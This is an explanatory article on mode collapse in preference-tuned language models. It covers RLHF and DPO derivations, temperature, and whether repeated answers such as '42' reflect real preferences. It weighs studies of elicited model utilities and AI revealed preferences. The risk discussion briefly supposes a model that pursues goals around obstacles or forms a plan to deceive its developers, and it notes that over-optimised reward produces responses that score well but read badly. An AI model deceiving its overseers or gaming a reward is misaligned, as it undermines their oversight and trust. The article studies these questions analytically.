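# Mode collapse after preference tuning, and whether it shows real preferences in language models

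## What preference tuning does to a model, and what "preference" can mean

Mode collapse occurs when a language model concentrates its outputs on a few answers although many would serve equally well. It appears, or gets much worse, when developers turn a model that only predicts text into a chat assistant. This process includes preference tuning, which trains the model towards outputs that human raters score highly. In statistics, the mode of a distribution is its most probable value. The term "mode collapse" comes from older work on generative models, some of which produced near copies of a handful of pictures.

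Users mostly notice mode collapse as sameness. According to *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, tuned models steer unrhymed verse towards rhyme, fail at producing random numbers, and write in a style that readers now recognise on sight. Habits like these make it tempting to say that a model likes rhyme or prefers a certain number. Whether such descriptions are right matters for judging AI risk, because a system with preferences of its own might act on them.

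In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a uniform random integer between 1 and 100, 200 times. Uniform sampling would return each number about twice on average. The model answered 42 in more than three-quarters of the calls, although nothing in the request makes 42 a better answer than any other number in the range.

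### How a model arrives at an answer

Given a prompt, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts these scores into probabilities, which form the model's output distribution for that prompt. A separate program, the sampler, draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new scores for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities its tokens had when they were drawn.

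Sampling is unnecessary for very short answers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the probability of each integer directly from the model's scores. The same number can begin with or without a space, so Ansari added the probabilities of the two spellings. Ansari also multiplied each result by the probability that the model stops there, since otherwise the opening digit of "17" would count towards the answer "1". The calculation shows that one prompt fixes one distribution, and that the 200 calls to GPT-4o only estimate it. A count of answers also reflects whatever the sampler does to the distribution after the model computes it.

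Temperature is the sampler's best-known setting. The sampler divides every logit by the temperature T before converting the logits to probabilities. If the logits of two candidates differ by d, the odds in favor of the higher one are exp(d/T) to 1. For a difference of 2, the odds are about 7 to 1 at temperature 1, less than 3 to 1 at temperature 2, and about 55 to 1 at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero, the sampler always picks the candidate with the highest logit.

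Raising the temperature can make a repetitive model more varied if its distribution is mildly lopsided, but the distributions of tuned models are often far more lopsided than that. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to sample from a series of target distributions and found differences of 3.75 to more than 16 between its top two logits. A difference of 14 gives odds of over a million to one. Reducing those odds to a 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17, but OpenAI's interface stops at 2, where the odds are still about 1,100 to 1. Even the smallest difference they found would need a temperature above 4 for the same split. Temperatures this high would also do harm elsewhere, because they raise the probability of thousands of irrelevant tokens along with the neglected good ones.

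### From base model to assistant

An assistant starts as a base model, trained only to predict the next token of a very large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares the two. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an act on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same base model, answers in two sentences and stops.

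Post-training is the name for everything that produces this change. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the classic recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, where they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT.

The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning. Forty contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to predict those responses token by token, as it had learned to predict web text. The training set held about 13,000 prompts. A model can learn the question-and-answer format and much of the contractors' style from this training.

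Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A large part of the method's appeal is that people find it much easier to pick the better of two summaries than to write an excellent one.

People cannot rank responses fast enough to keep up with millions of training updates, so the researchers fitted a reward model to the human rankings. This is a second language model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score. In the usual version, called the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted chance that a rater picks response A over response B is 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are their scores. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of three gives 95. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible.

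The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes responses to fresh prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores each response, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) includes in its formal statement of this step a term that can penalise the model for moving away from its starting distribution. Developers want this penalty because the reward model only approximates the raters, and a model that is optimised too strongly for its scores produces responses that score well but read badly. The strength of the penalty also affects how narrow the final distribution becomes.

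Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the model directly on the pairs, widening the probability gap between the response a rater chose and the one the rater rejected, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. Lambert dates its breakthrough in open models to late 2023. Many current recipes add a further stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where the reward depends on correctness rather than on raters' preferences.

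Raters always judge single responses. A contractor comparing two answers to one prompt never sees what the model would have written on the next 200 attempts, so a model that always says 42 gives an acceptable answer each time. Jang and colleagues argue that rewards of this kind make repeating the one best answer the optimal policy. This argument is sound, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because they found the same narrowing in a Mistral model whose public description mentions supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning from human feedback.

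### Measuring the collapse

Researchers commonly use total variation distance to measure how far a model's distribution of answers is from the target distribution. It is the share of probability that would have to move to other options to match the target, and it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the target and actual probability of each option. Halving the sum avoids counting misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is in excess.

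Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose among three options with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, one choice per call.

| Option | Target | GPT-4o over 200 calls | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

The gaps add up to 0.95, and the distance is half that sum, or about 0.48 (the measured shares sum to 1.01 because of rounding). Nearly half of the model's answers would have to change to match the target. A model that always gave the first option would have a distance of 0.50, so GPT-4o came close to not sampling at all.

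Total variation distance measures any departure from the target, so it can't identify mode collapse by itself. Suppose a model swapped the first and third probabilities and answered 0.20, 0.30, 0.50. Its distance from the target would be 0.30, a serious error, but its answers would be as varied as the target's. Identifying mode collapse also requires looking at the modal answer, the single answer with the highest probability, and how much probability has shifted to it. Whether a concentrated distribution is a problem also depends on the question. A model that always answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France has a very concentrated distribution, and that is correct.

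### Three things that go by the name of preference

The term "preference" entered the field through economics. Casper and colleagues trace reinforcement learning from human feedback to revealed preference theory, which holds that one can learn what an actor wants from the actor's choices. In preference tuning, the actors are the human raters, whose preferences are recorded in the training data. Ouyang and colleagues said they had used mostly the preferences of their own contractors and researchers, which they distinguished from any broader notion of human values. Even applied to people, the term is a simplification. Lambert points out that people's preferences drift over time, that the way an interface displays the options can sway a choice, and that a reward model reduces many considerations to one number.

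Researchers measure an elicited preference from the model's own answers. They ask the model to choose between two outcomes, repeat this over many pairs, and fit a score to each outcome, so that a larger difference in scores corresponds to a more consistent choice. The math closely resembles that of the reward model, with the language model as the rater. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) uses a version of this method with outcomes such as 60 giant pandas surviving or a thousand people from a particular country escaping a terminal illness. If the fitted scores predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, the model's answers form a coherent ranking. This is a real finding about the model, but only about how it answers one kind of question.

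A motivating preference changes what a system does elsewhere to get the thing it prefers. A traveller with a motivating preference for window seats books early, pays a little more, and asks at the desk when the website shows none left. This is usually what people mean by desires and goals. Zhou and Ackerman make the same distinction, noting that a ranking from pairwise choices does not establish that the top-ranked outcome motivates anything. In their own writing tasks, the top-ranked outcome did not.

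"The model prefers 42" could be a claim about the raters, an elicited ranking, or motivation. As a claim about the raters, it is almost certainly false, since contractors are very unlikely to have compared 42 with 57. At most they favoured something else, such as a certain tone or directness, and training on those judgments happened to sharpen the distribution around 42. As a claim about an elicited ranking, it might be true, but the 200 calls do not show it. Testing it would require offering the model 42 against 57, and 42 against 37, and checking whether its choices are consistent. As a claim about motivation, it means that the model would do something to bring 42 about, which cannot be tested by counting random numbers.

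The calls do show a habit, an output the model gives far more often than equally suitable alternatives. Using "preference" for every reading makes each one seem to support the next, even though none follows from the one before. Someone could reason that developers trained the model on preferences, so it has preferences; that it keeps choosing 42, so 42 must be one of them; and that it tries to satisfy them, because things with preferences do.

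### Why the difference matters for judging risk

Worries about misaligned AI are mostly about motivating preferences. A system that pursues a goal is dangerous because, when one route is blocked, it takes another, including routes nobody thought to block. In the UK AI Security Institute study *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues note that this concern assumes both that models have consistent preferences and that these preferences influence behaviour. They found much clearer evidence for the first assumption than for the second.

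A system can produce the same result reliably with or without a goal. A chess program chooses moves by where they lead, so if its opponent defends against one mating attack, it switches to another. A loaded die lands on six far more often than a fair die would, but if the table is tilted so that six comes up less, nothing in the die compensates. Someone who recorded only the program's wins and the die's sixes would see two reliable regularities and could not tell which came from a goal. Recording more results would not help, because a goal and a habit both predict repetition.

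The useful evidence comes from blocking one path to a model's favoured answer while leaving others open. Jang and colleagues instead ruled out the answer itself when they told GPT-4o not to pick 42, and it mostly gave 37. A system trying to produce 42 could still have written "six times seven". The switch to 37 can look like adaptation, but a sharpened distribution with its top entry removed would produce the same result. So would a person with a second favourite, so the switch by itself doesn't show whether the model has a preference.

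One mistake is to treat a quirk of the output distribution as a sign of a hidden goal. Someone who does this may spend scarce safety effort on it, or conclude that the model would feel frustrated when denied its favourite number. The mistake matters more when the quirk concerns something more serious than numbers. For example, some rankings elicited from models place unequal values on people of different nationalities. This may be only a pattern in answers to forced choices, though it sounds like the beginnings of a sinister agenda. Zhou and Ackerman regard their results as a reason not to treat such rankings as a safety concern in themselves.

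The opposite mistake is to dismiss a goal as a habit. Zhou and Ackerman acknowledge that cost kept them from testing the latest frontier models, and that goal-like behaviour could still emerge in settings or systems they did not cover. For random numbers and rhymes, this mistake seems unlikely and would do little harm. The danger is that the dismissal becomes a reflex. Every output of a language model comes from an output distribution, including the steps of a plan to deceive its developers, if a model ever formed one. It is therefore always true that a behaviour is "just the distribution", so this can't distinguish habits from goals.

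## The view that the habits are only a sharpened output distribution

People who call a habit a sharpened output distribution claim that one can predict from the training objective alone which answers a tuned model will repeat, and roughly how often. This goes beyond the truism that every output comes from a distribution. If one can already predict from the objective that a model will answer 42 nearly every time, there is no need to suppose that the model prefers 42.

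### The optimum of the training objective

For a single prompt x, the reinforcement learning step searches for the distribution π that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

Here y is a possible answer and r(x,y) is the reward model's score for it. π(y|x) is the probability that the tuned model gives y in reply to x, and π0(y|x) is the probability that the model gave it before this step. E[r(x,y)] is the average score of the tuned model's answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model has moved from the earlier one. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) over the tuned model's answers, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Developers choose β, a positive number that sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

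One distribution maximises this expression:

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π0(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Most papers drop Z and write π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), which means that each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

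To prove this, we take logarithms of the formula and rearrange to get r = β(log π* − log π0 + log Z). Substituting this for r in the objective cancels the log π0 terms and leaves β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when KL(π‖π*) is zero, which means when π equals π*.

Dividing the formula for an answer A by the formula for an answer B removes Z and leaves the odds between them:

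π*(A)/π*(B) = π0(A)/π0(B) · exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) base their argument in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* on this ratio. With a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the better-scoring answer becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other, even if both were equally likely before tuning. They conclude that a narrow distribution is often the correct solution to the problem developers set, and that it would still result with unlimited computing power, good data and perfect optimisation.

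The derivation doesn't involve language, a network, or anything that could want something. GX-Chen and colleagues also ran the training on a bare list of 100 numbers, one for each entry in a made-up vocabulary. When β was low, the list collapsed onto the entry with the highest reward. The view is persuasive mainly because it would be odd to say that a list of 100 numbers has a favourite.

### From a slight lean to near-certainty

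Suppose two responses are identical except that one has "big" where the other has "large", and the starting model is equally likely to write either. Raters choose the "big" version 55 per cent of the time, which is barely a preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this split corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

If β is 1, the tuned model's odds of writing "big" are exp(0.2), or 1.22 to 1, so it writes "big" 55 per cent of the time, as often as the raters chose it. If β is 0.2, the exponent is 1, the odds are 2.7 to 1, and the share is 73 per cent. If β is 0.05, the exponent is 4, the odds are about 55 to 1, and the share is 98 per cent. The raters' preference is the same in all three cases. The table also includes a pair on which raters split 80 to 20.

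| β | Tuned model's share when raters split 55–45 | Tuned model's share when raters split 80–20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 99.9999% |
| 0.05 | 98% | over 99.9999% |

The result also depends on the starting model's tendencies. If it had favoured "large" three to one, "big" would reach only 48 per cent at a β of 0.2, but 95 per cent at 0.05. GX-Chen and colleagues give the general rule that two answers tie when β equals the reward gap divided by the difference between their starting log-probabilities, which here is about 0.18. Below that value, the raters' slight preference for "big" outweighs the starting model's strong tendency towards "large". "Sharpened" is therefore a loose word for what this objective does, because the reward term can reverse an old tendency as well as exaggerate it.

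Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the result for populations of raters who disagree. If a share p of the raters prefers an answer, the optimal policy under RLHF or DPO gives it a probability proportional to π0·p^(1/β). They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' shares to between the tenth and the hundredth power. In one of their examples, a survey asks how best to reduce income inequality, and 55 per cent choose a higher minimum wage, 20 per cent education and training, 15 per cent a universal basic income and 10 per cent lower taxes on the wealthy. If we treat those shares as Bradley-Terry strengths and take the tenth power, the minimum wage gets over 99.99 per cent. The model would then appear to hold a firm political conviction, even though 45 per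 cent of the raters preferred another answer.

On this view, if raters have no strong preference between two synonyms and split nearly evenly, the optimal policy will still choose one of them almost every time. Even raters with no preference at all would not guarantee variety, because the reward model only approximates their judgments. If it wrongly scores "big" 0.2 points above "large", the effect on the tuned model is the same as that of a real 55–45 split.

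These percentages depend on the scale of the rewards, so a developer who rescales the rewards before training changes the effect of a given β. A larger β would preserve more variety, but Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that it also holds the model close to its starting point, which fits people's preferences less well.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It includes a corollary that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because an exponential is never zero and so every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. This is correct if "collapse" means that alternatives vanish altogether, but hardly any user will ever see an answer with a probability of 0.0001 per cent.

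The best evidence that the KL penalty is responsible comes from changing it. The penalty is the sum of two parts. One penalizes answers that the starting model found unlikely, and the other, an entropy term, rewards the model for spreading its probability widely. Ordinary training gives both parts the same weight, β. Slocum and colleagues gave the entropy term its own weight, α, and proved that at α = 1 the model reproduces the raters' shares without distortion, apart from the influence of the starting model. They then tuned Mistral 7B on the same preference data with DPO and with α at twice β, and had each version write 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The DPO version mostly repeated the same name for the doctor, the same gender and the same family relationship. With α at twice β, the stories varied much more and stayed mostly fluent, whereas raising DPO's sampling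 temperature to 1.4 produced strings of non-words. The DPO model's apparent preference for doctors called Amelia therefore weakens when a developer changes one coefficient.

### Answers that earn the same reward

Amplifying raters' opinions cannot explain why tuned models so often answer 42, because raters almost certainly expressed no opinion about it. If every integer earns the same reward, the exponential factor cancels, and the odds between any two numbers stay as they were in the starting model, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove this. Training with equal rewards never makes a rare answer more likely, but at the optimum it doesn't make one less likely either. A model that answered 42 a tenth of the time before tuning should still do so a tenth of the time afterwards.

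Sharpening in the strict sense, which raises every probability to the same power γ and then rescales the results to add up to 1, would produce the observed habit. Suppose that the starting model gives 42 a probability of 10 per cent and that the other 99 integers share the remaining 90 per cent equally. Then 42 is 11 times as likely as each other number. Squaring all the probabilities makes it 121 times as likely, which gives 42 a share of 121/220, or 55 per cent. Cubing them makes it 1,331 times as likely and raises its share to 93 per cent. A mild lean towards 42 thus becomes a very strong one, even though the exponent is the same for every number. From this starting point, an exponent of about 2.4 would give 42 the three-quarters share it had in GPT-4o's answers, although how often GPT-4o's own base model says 42 is not public.

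Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a source for the exponent. They suspect that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that people find familiar and predictable text more pleasant and more credible, and so mark it up regardless of its merits. To model this, they split the reward into the true usefulness of an answer and a bonus of α·log π0(y|x), where π0 now serves as a measure of how typical the text is. (This α is a different quantity from the entropy weight of Slocum and colleagues.) In the optimum, the bonus turns into an extra power of π0:

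π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x,y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If the bias α equals β, the starting probabilities are squared, and if it is twice β, they are cubed. Where many answers are equally useful, as with jokes or random numbers, the exponential term is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, computed how probable each response was under two base models, and estimated how much that probability added to the helpfulness rating. The weight was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07, which is far too large for chance. The data support the direction of the effect much better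 than its size, because two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness. A base model may well assign the clearer one a higher probability, so some of the weight could reflect real quality. The 0.57 also can't be used in the formula in place of a developer's β, because it was fitted to the average probability per token and to HelpSteer's own rating scale.

If tuning has only sharpened the distribution, the broader one might still be recoverable, and the same team found a simple way to recover much of it. They asked for five jokes with the probability of each, instead of one joke. A direct request for a joke about cars returned the same flat-tyre joke all five times, while the reworded request returned five different jokes. The method raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. When asked directly for a US state, models answered California 95 per cent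 of the time, but the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote down came close to how often each state's name occurs in a large body of pretraining text. This is consistent with Jang, Kim and Lee's finding that models can describe distributions they fail to sample from. It is some evidence against calling California a favourite, but not decisive, since a person with a favourite joke can also list four others.

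Collapse can also come from the training process, because real runs often miss the optimum that the formula describes. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. Under the formula, the model should have kept its original odds between the two numbers. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, it ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The researchers then changed the reward so that the number the starting model gave less often earned more, by just enough to cancel the original odds. With this reward, many runs produced 1 and 2 nearly equally often.

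Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the drift with an idealised model of learning. An answer's advantage is the amount by which its reward exceeds the model's current average. In their equation, the push that training gives an answer is its advantage multiplied by its current probability. Suppose A and B are both correct, with probabilities of 30 and 20 per cent, and the other half of the model's answers are wrong. The average reward is 0.5, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.5. A's push is 0.15 and B's is 0.10, so A's lead grows although the two answers are equally good. A's larger probability then gives it a larger push at the next step. The paper calls the resulting collapse inevitable. But its theorem leaves out the KL penalty, which pulls the odds back towards their original values. The push also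 weakens as the wrong answers disappear and the advantages shrink. How far a real model drifts will depend on β and on the length of training.

They also trained an agent to move around a small grid with four equally rewarded regions. Under a standard algorithm, the agent went mostly to one region, but it visited all four when each reward was divided by how often its outcome occurred. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another cause. A network often cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly, and when β is small, the best distribution it can represent is whichever one gives valid answers even slightly more often than the others, however narrow it is. This prediction comes with no estimate of how much collapse the effect accounts for.

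Lanchantin and colleagues saw the effect in output closer to what users notice. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an already tuned model, for 10,000 random characters, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, and it named more than a tenth of them Astrid. They then trained it further with DPO, rewarding any correctly formatted answer regardless of its content, and variety still fell.

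### Giving the best answer every time

Another defence of the view appeals to the purpose of an assistant. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post that brought the topic to many researchers' attention, mainly discussed text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that kept returning to the same few continuations. One commenter on the post argued that this was largely intended. OpenAI wanted a model that did what the user asked as well as it could, and such a model has no reason to sample from the range of things people might have written. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true and the model's probability for it is 80 per cent. A text predictor would answer "yes" four times in five and "no" the rest of the time, while a good assistant would answer "probably" every time.

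The argument explains concentration in most ordinary uses, where users want one reliable answer, and also in cases where nobody intended it. The commenter suspected that fine-tuning teaches a model to give its temperature-zero answer wherever it can, because that answer is the most likely to be correct, and that this habit carries over to other prompts much as if every logit had grown. Doubling every logit squares the next-token probabilities and renormalizes them, which is the operation that raised 42 from 10 to 55 per cent. On this account, a collapsed random number is a side effect of good training for questions that have correct answers.

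*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) contains the argument that even if a reward captured human preferences perfectly and one text was the best, nobody would want a language model that produced only that text. A single answer also doesn't serve users who want several drafts to choose from, or methods that solve problems by taking a majority vote over many attempts. A less capable model may learn to answer "yes" every time instead of learning to answer "probably". Slocum and colleagues concede, however, that some overweighting of the majority can help. Raters in their preference dataset disagreed with one another 37 per cent of the time, and if much of that was careless error, a model that follows the majority filters the errors out. This dispute is about how much concentration is desirable, and both sides can agree on what causes it.

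The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF, but its author later added a correction saying that, according to credible sources, OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. A reward minus a KL penalty therefore cannot literally explain the case that made mode collapse famous. According to others in the discussion, OpenAI fine-tuned the model on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given top marks. GX-Chen and colleagues observe that training on filtered, high-scoring outputs can approximate the same tilted distribution, so the formula may describe this model approximately, but not exactly.

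### What the origin of a habit leaves open

This view is well supported for the small habits. A lean of five percentage points among raters, or a top answer that starts with a tenth of the probability, is enough to produce near-certain answers at ordinary settings, and researchers have weakened several such habits by changing one term in the objective. A tuned model's repetition is therefore almost no evidence that it has a goal, but this doesn't show that the model has none.

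The formula specifies probabilities but not how a network computes them. If developers rewarded a model for winning at chess, the optimum would again be the starting distribution multiplied by exp(r/β), and a network might come close to it by looking ahead for wins, as a chess program does. The list of 100 numbers shows that collapse can occur without anything pursuing a goal, but a large network may collapse differently.

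Outside AI as well, explaining how a preference arose does not show that it isn't real. Natural selection explains why people like sugar in terms of genes and survival, but people still want sugar and will make an effort to get it.

The derivation also treats each prompt separately. It determines how an ideally trained model responds to the prompts in its training set, but not to other prompts. In a new kind of document, a model tuned to write "big" might use the word as often as it did before tuning, or it might keep the new habit. In principle, it might also steer a conversation towards subjects that call for the word. All three behaviours are compatible with the same optimum on the training prompts, but only the last would be a motivating preference.

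## The view that a stable tendency is a preference

People who say that a tuned model prefers certain answers can accept every step of that derivation, because their disagreement is about what a preference is. They hold that a model has a preference if it reliably gives one answer where it could have given others, and that nothing more needs to be found inside it.

### Preferring as reliable choosing

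The simplest version of this view comes from economics. In 1948 Paul Samuelson set out a theory of consumers based on their purchases, which assumes nothing about the satisfaction they feel. A shopper who buys apples when pears were equally affordable has revealed a preference for apples. The theory requires little more than consistency, meaning that with the same money and the same prices, that shopper should not buy the pears tomorrow.

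Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) apply this view to language models in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They define a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, so they can leave aside whether models are conscious or feel pleasure. GPT-4o's repeated choice of 42 seems to meet this definition easily, and would count as a preference for 42 over every other number in the range.

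Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that the mathematics on the two sides of the dispute can be identical. They start from a 1972 model of choice by the economist Daniel McFadden. In it, each option has a utility V, random noise shifts every utility a little, and the person takes whichever option comes out highest. For one particular shape of noise, the chance of choosing option i is

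P(i) = exp(V_i) / Σ exp(V_j)

where the sum runs over all the options. The same formula turns a model's logits into probabilities. When a model must state its choice in a single token, one can therefore read its logits as utilities, and "a sharpened distribution" and "a strong preference" become two names for one list of numbers.

The identity is exact, but it doesn't show that a model has preferences, because any network that ends in this formula has utilities in the same sense, including one that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. A user can also double every difference in utility by halving the temperature, and it would be strange to think that this setting changes how strongly a model prefers 42.

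The formula doesn't establish whether the utilities stay the same when the set of options changes. Buchanan and Foster test this with six conditions from economic theory. Every model they studied met monotonicity, roughly the condition that more of a good thing should be preferred to less of it. The models' choices were also highly transitive, meaning that a model that picked A over B and B over C usually picked A over C. These results are more informative than the formula because a model could have failed to meet the conditions.

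### Utility Engineering

The best-known empirical case for the view is that of Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, among them receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They put these to 23 models in pairs, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply, and fitted a utility to each outcome. Their formula treats the utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so that

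P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have means one unit apart and variances of 1, the model should pick the better one 76 per cent of the time.

The choices fit a single ranking, and the fit was better for more capable models. The largest models made circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, less than 1 per cent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman later got similar results from seven newer models, with 94 per cent accuracy on choices they had held back.

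Mazeika and colleagues take the fit as evidence that models don't merely repeat opinions from their training text. If a model repeated scattered biases, its answers to unrelated questions would have no obvious reason to fall on one scale. The team also trained simple classifiers to predict the utilities from the network's internal activity, and these worked better in larger models. So the ranking is not only a pattern that outsiders impose on the answers.

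Their test with open questions comes closest to the habits at issue here. They asked, for example, which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, and checked whether its answer was the painting with the highest fitted utility. The two matched more than 60 per cent of the time in the largest models. A preference would explain this result, but so would fame, since a much-discussed painting is likely both to be named in answer to an open question and to win pairwise comparisons.

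Some models tend to answer "A" whichever option is labelled A. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and pooled the replies, so a model that always answers "A" is scored as indifferent. Wang and colleagues fitted a separate term for position and removed its effect from their scores. In one of their experiments, six of their 20 models favoured one position strongly enough to pick it in at least about 76 per cent of otherwise even choices.

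Always answering "A" is as stable a disposition as any in these studies, yet both teams remove it from their rankings. They evidently think a preference has to be about what an option is, not where it appears on the page. This is sensible, but it adds a condition to the definition they started from. They therefore also need to show whether the habit of answering 42 concerns the number or only the token that tends to follow a certain kind of request.

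### Making models do what they choose

Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on stated preferences, where the model names the outcome it would like but nothing happens as a result. To give the choices consequences, Wang and colleagues required 20 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to carry out whichever task they picked.

In one experiment, models chose between two versions of the same job, one with exactly twice as much work as the other. Some jobs were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors or joke expansions of acronyms. When tedious and creative jobs were the same length, most models chose the short version more often for the tedious ones, and the gap was wider in more capable models. This difference suggests that the models weren't simply saving tokens.

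Another experiment links a habit directly to a choice. Researchers told each model that it had free time and could write about anything, and collected 20 essays from each. Another language model labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative" and 19 "whimsical", the next most common label. Memory was the theme of 38 essays, and attention was the theme of 28. Mode collapse produces this kind of narrowing, which appeared across models from ten companies.

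The researchers then worked backwards from such essays to questions that would call for them, and let the models choose between these and real questions from Quora. Nearly every model ranked the contemplative questions first, often by hundreds of Elo points, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. What the models wrote when free to write anything therefore predicted which of two tasks they would choose.

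This is the best evidence so far that a habit and a preference can be the same thing, but the quality of the writing may have affected the result. A language model produced the contemplative questions, while members of the public wrote the others. Wang and colleagues found separately that models prefer well-written questions, so the models may have favored the contemplative ones partly because they were better written. The taste for contemplation also depended on the setting. When the models had free time with a command line and web access, they chose different activities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew fractals and cellular automata, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

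### Desires as explanations

Interpretationist philosophers require more than reliable choice, but they don't require any particular machinery inside the system. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe the position as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They judge an explanation by its accuracy, its power (whether it makes predictions in many circumstances that one can specify independently) and its tractability (whether the predictions are easy to derive).

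Their example is a falling apple. Saying that it falls because it wants to reach the ground has no explanatory power, because our only evidence of when the apple wants to fall is the fall itself. A desire for coffee is more useful because it explains why a woman buys a cup and also predicts that she will not want another after several, and may want one again tomorrow.

"GPT-4o wants to say 42" looks more like the apple example. We infer the desire from the answers to one prompt, and it predicts only more of those answers. It would gain predictive power only if it also helped us predict what the model does in other situations.

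Much of this tradition rests on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. As Frankish (2024) explains in *What are large language models doing?*, Dennett held that we can predict a system from physics, from what its makers designed it to do, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he called the intentional stance. He thought we should take this stance only where it gives predictive power that we can't feasibly get from the other two approaches, and should never attribute a richer desire than the predictions need. We may say that a thermostat wants to keep something constant, but not that it has desires about rooms or boilers. When a model keeps answering 42, facts about its training already predict roughly as much as a desire would, so by Dennett's rule we shouldn't attribute one.

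Frankish applies the rule to each chatbot as a whole. He thinks chatbots have many beliefs but only one desire, to play what he calls the chat game by giving replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. They are, in his phrase, "conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have almost no desires. He treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as practice that improves their play. On this account, a model that says 42 is making an acceptable move. Its desire to play explains why it names a number in the right range but not why it names 42, just as a desire to play chess doesn't explain why a program always opens with the king's pawn.

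He thinks people have many desires because their talk belongs to a web of other behaviour, but the systems he had in mind only produced text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) points to coding agents, whose behaviour is more varied than conversation. They break a task into parts, write and test code across many files, and try again when a plan fails. Such agents may still have no tastes of their own, but we can no longer infer that from a lack of other behaviour.

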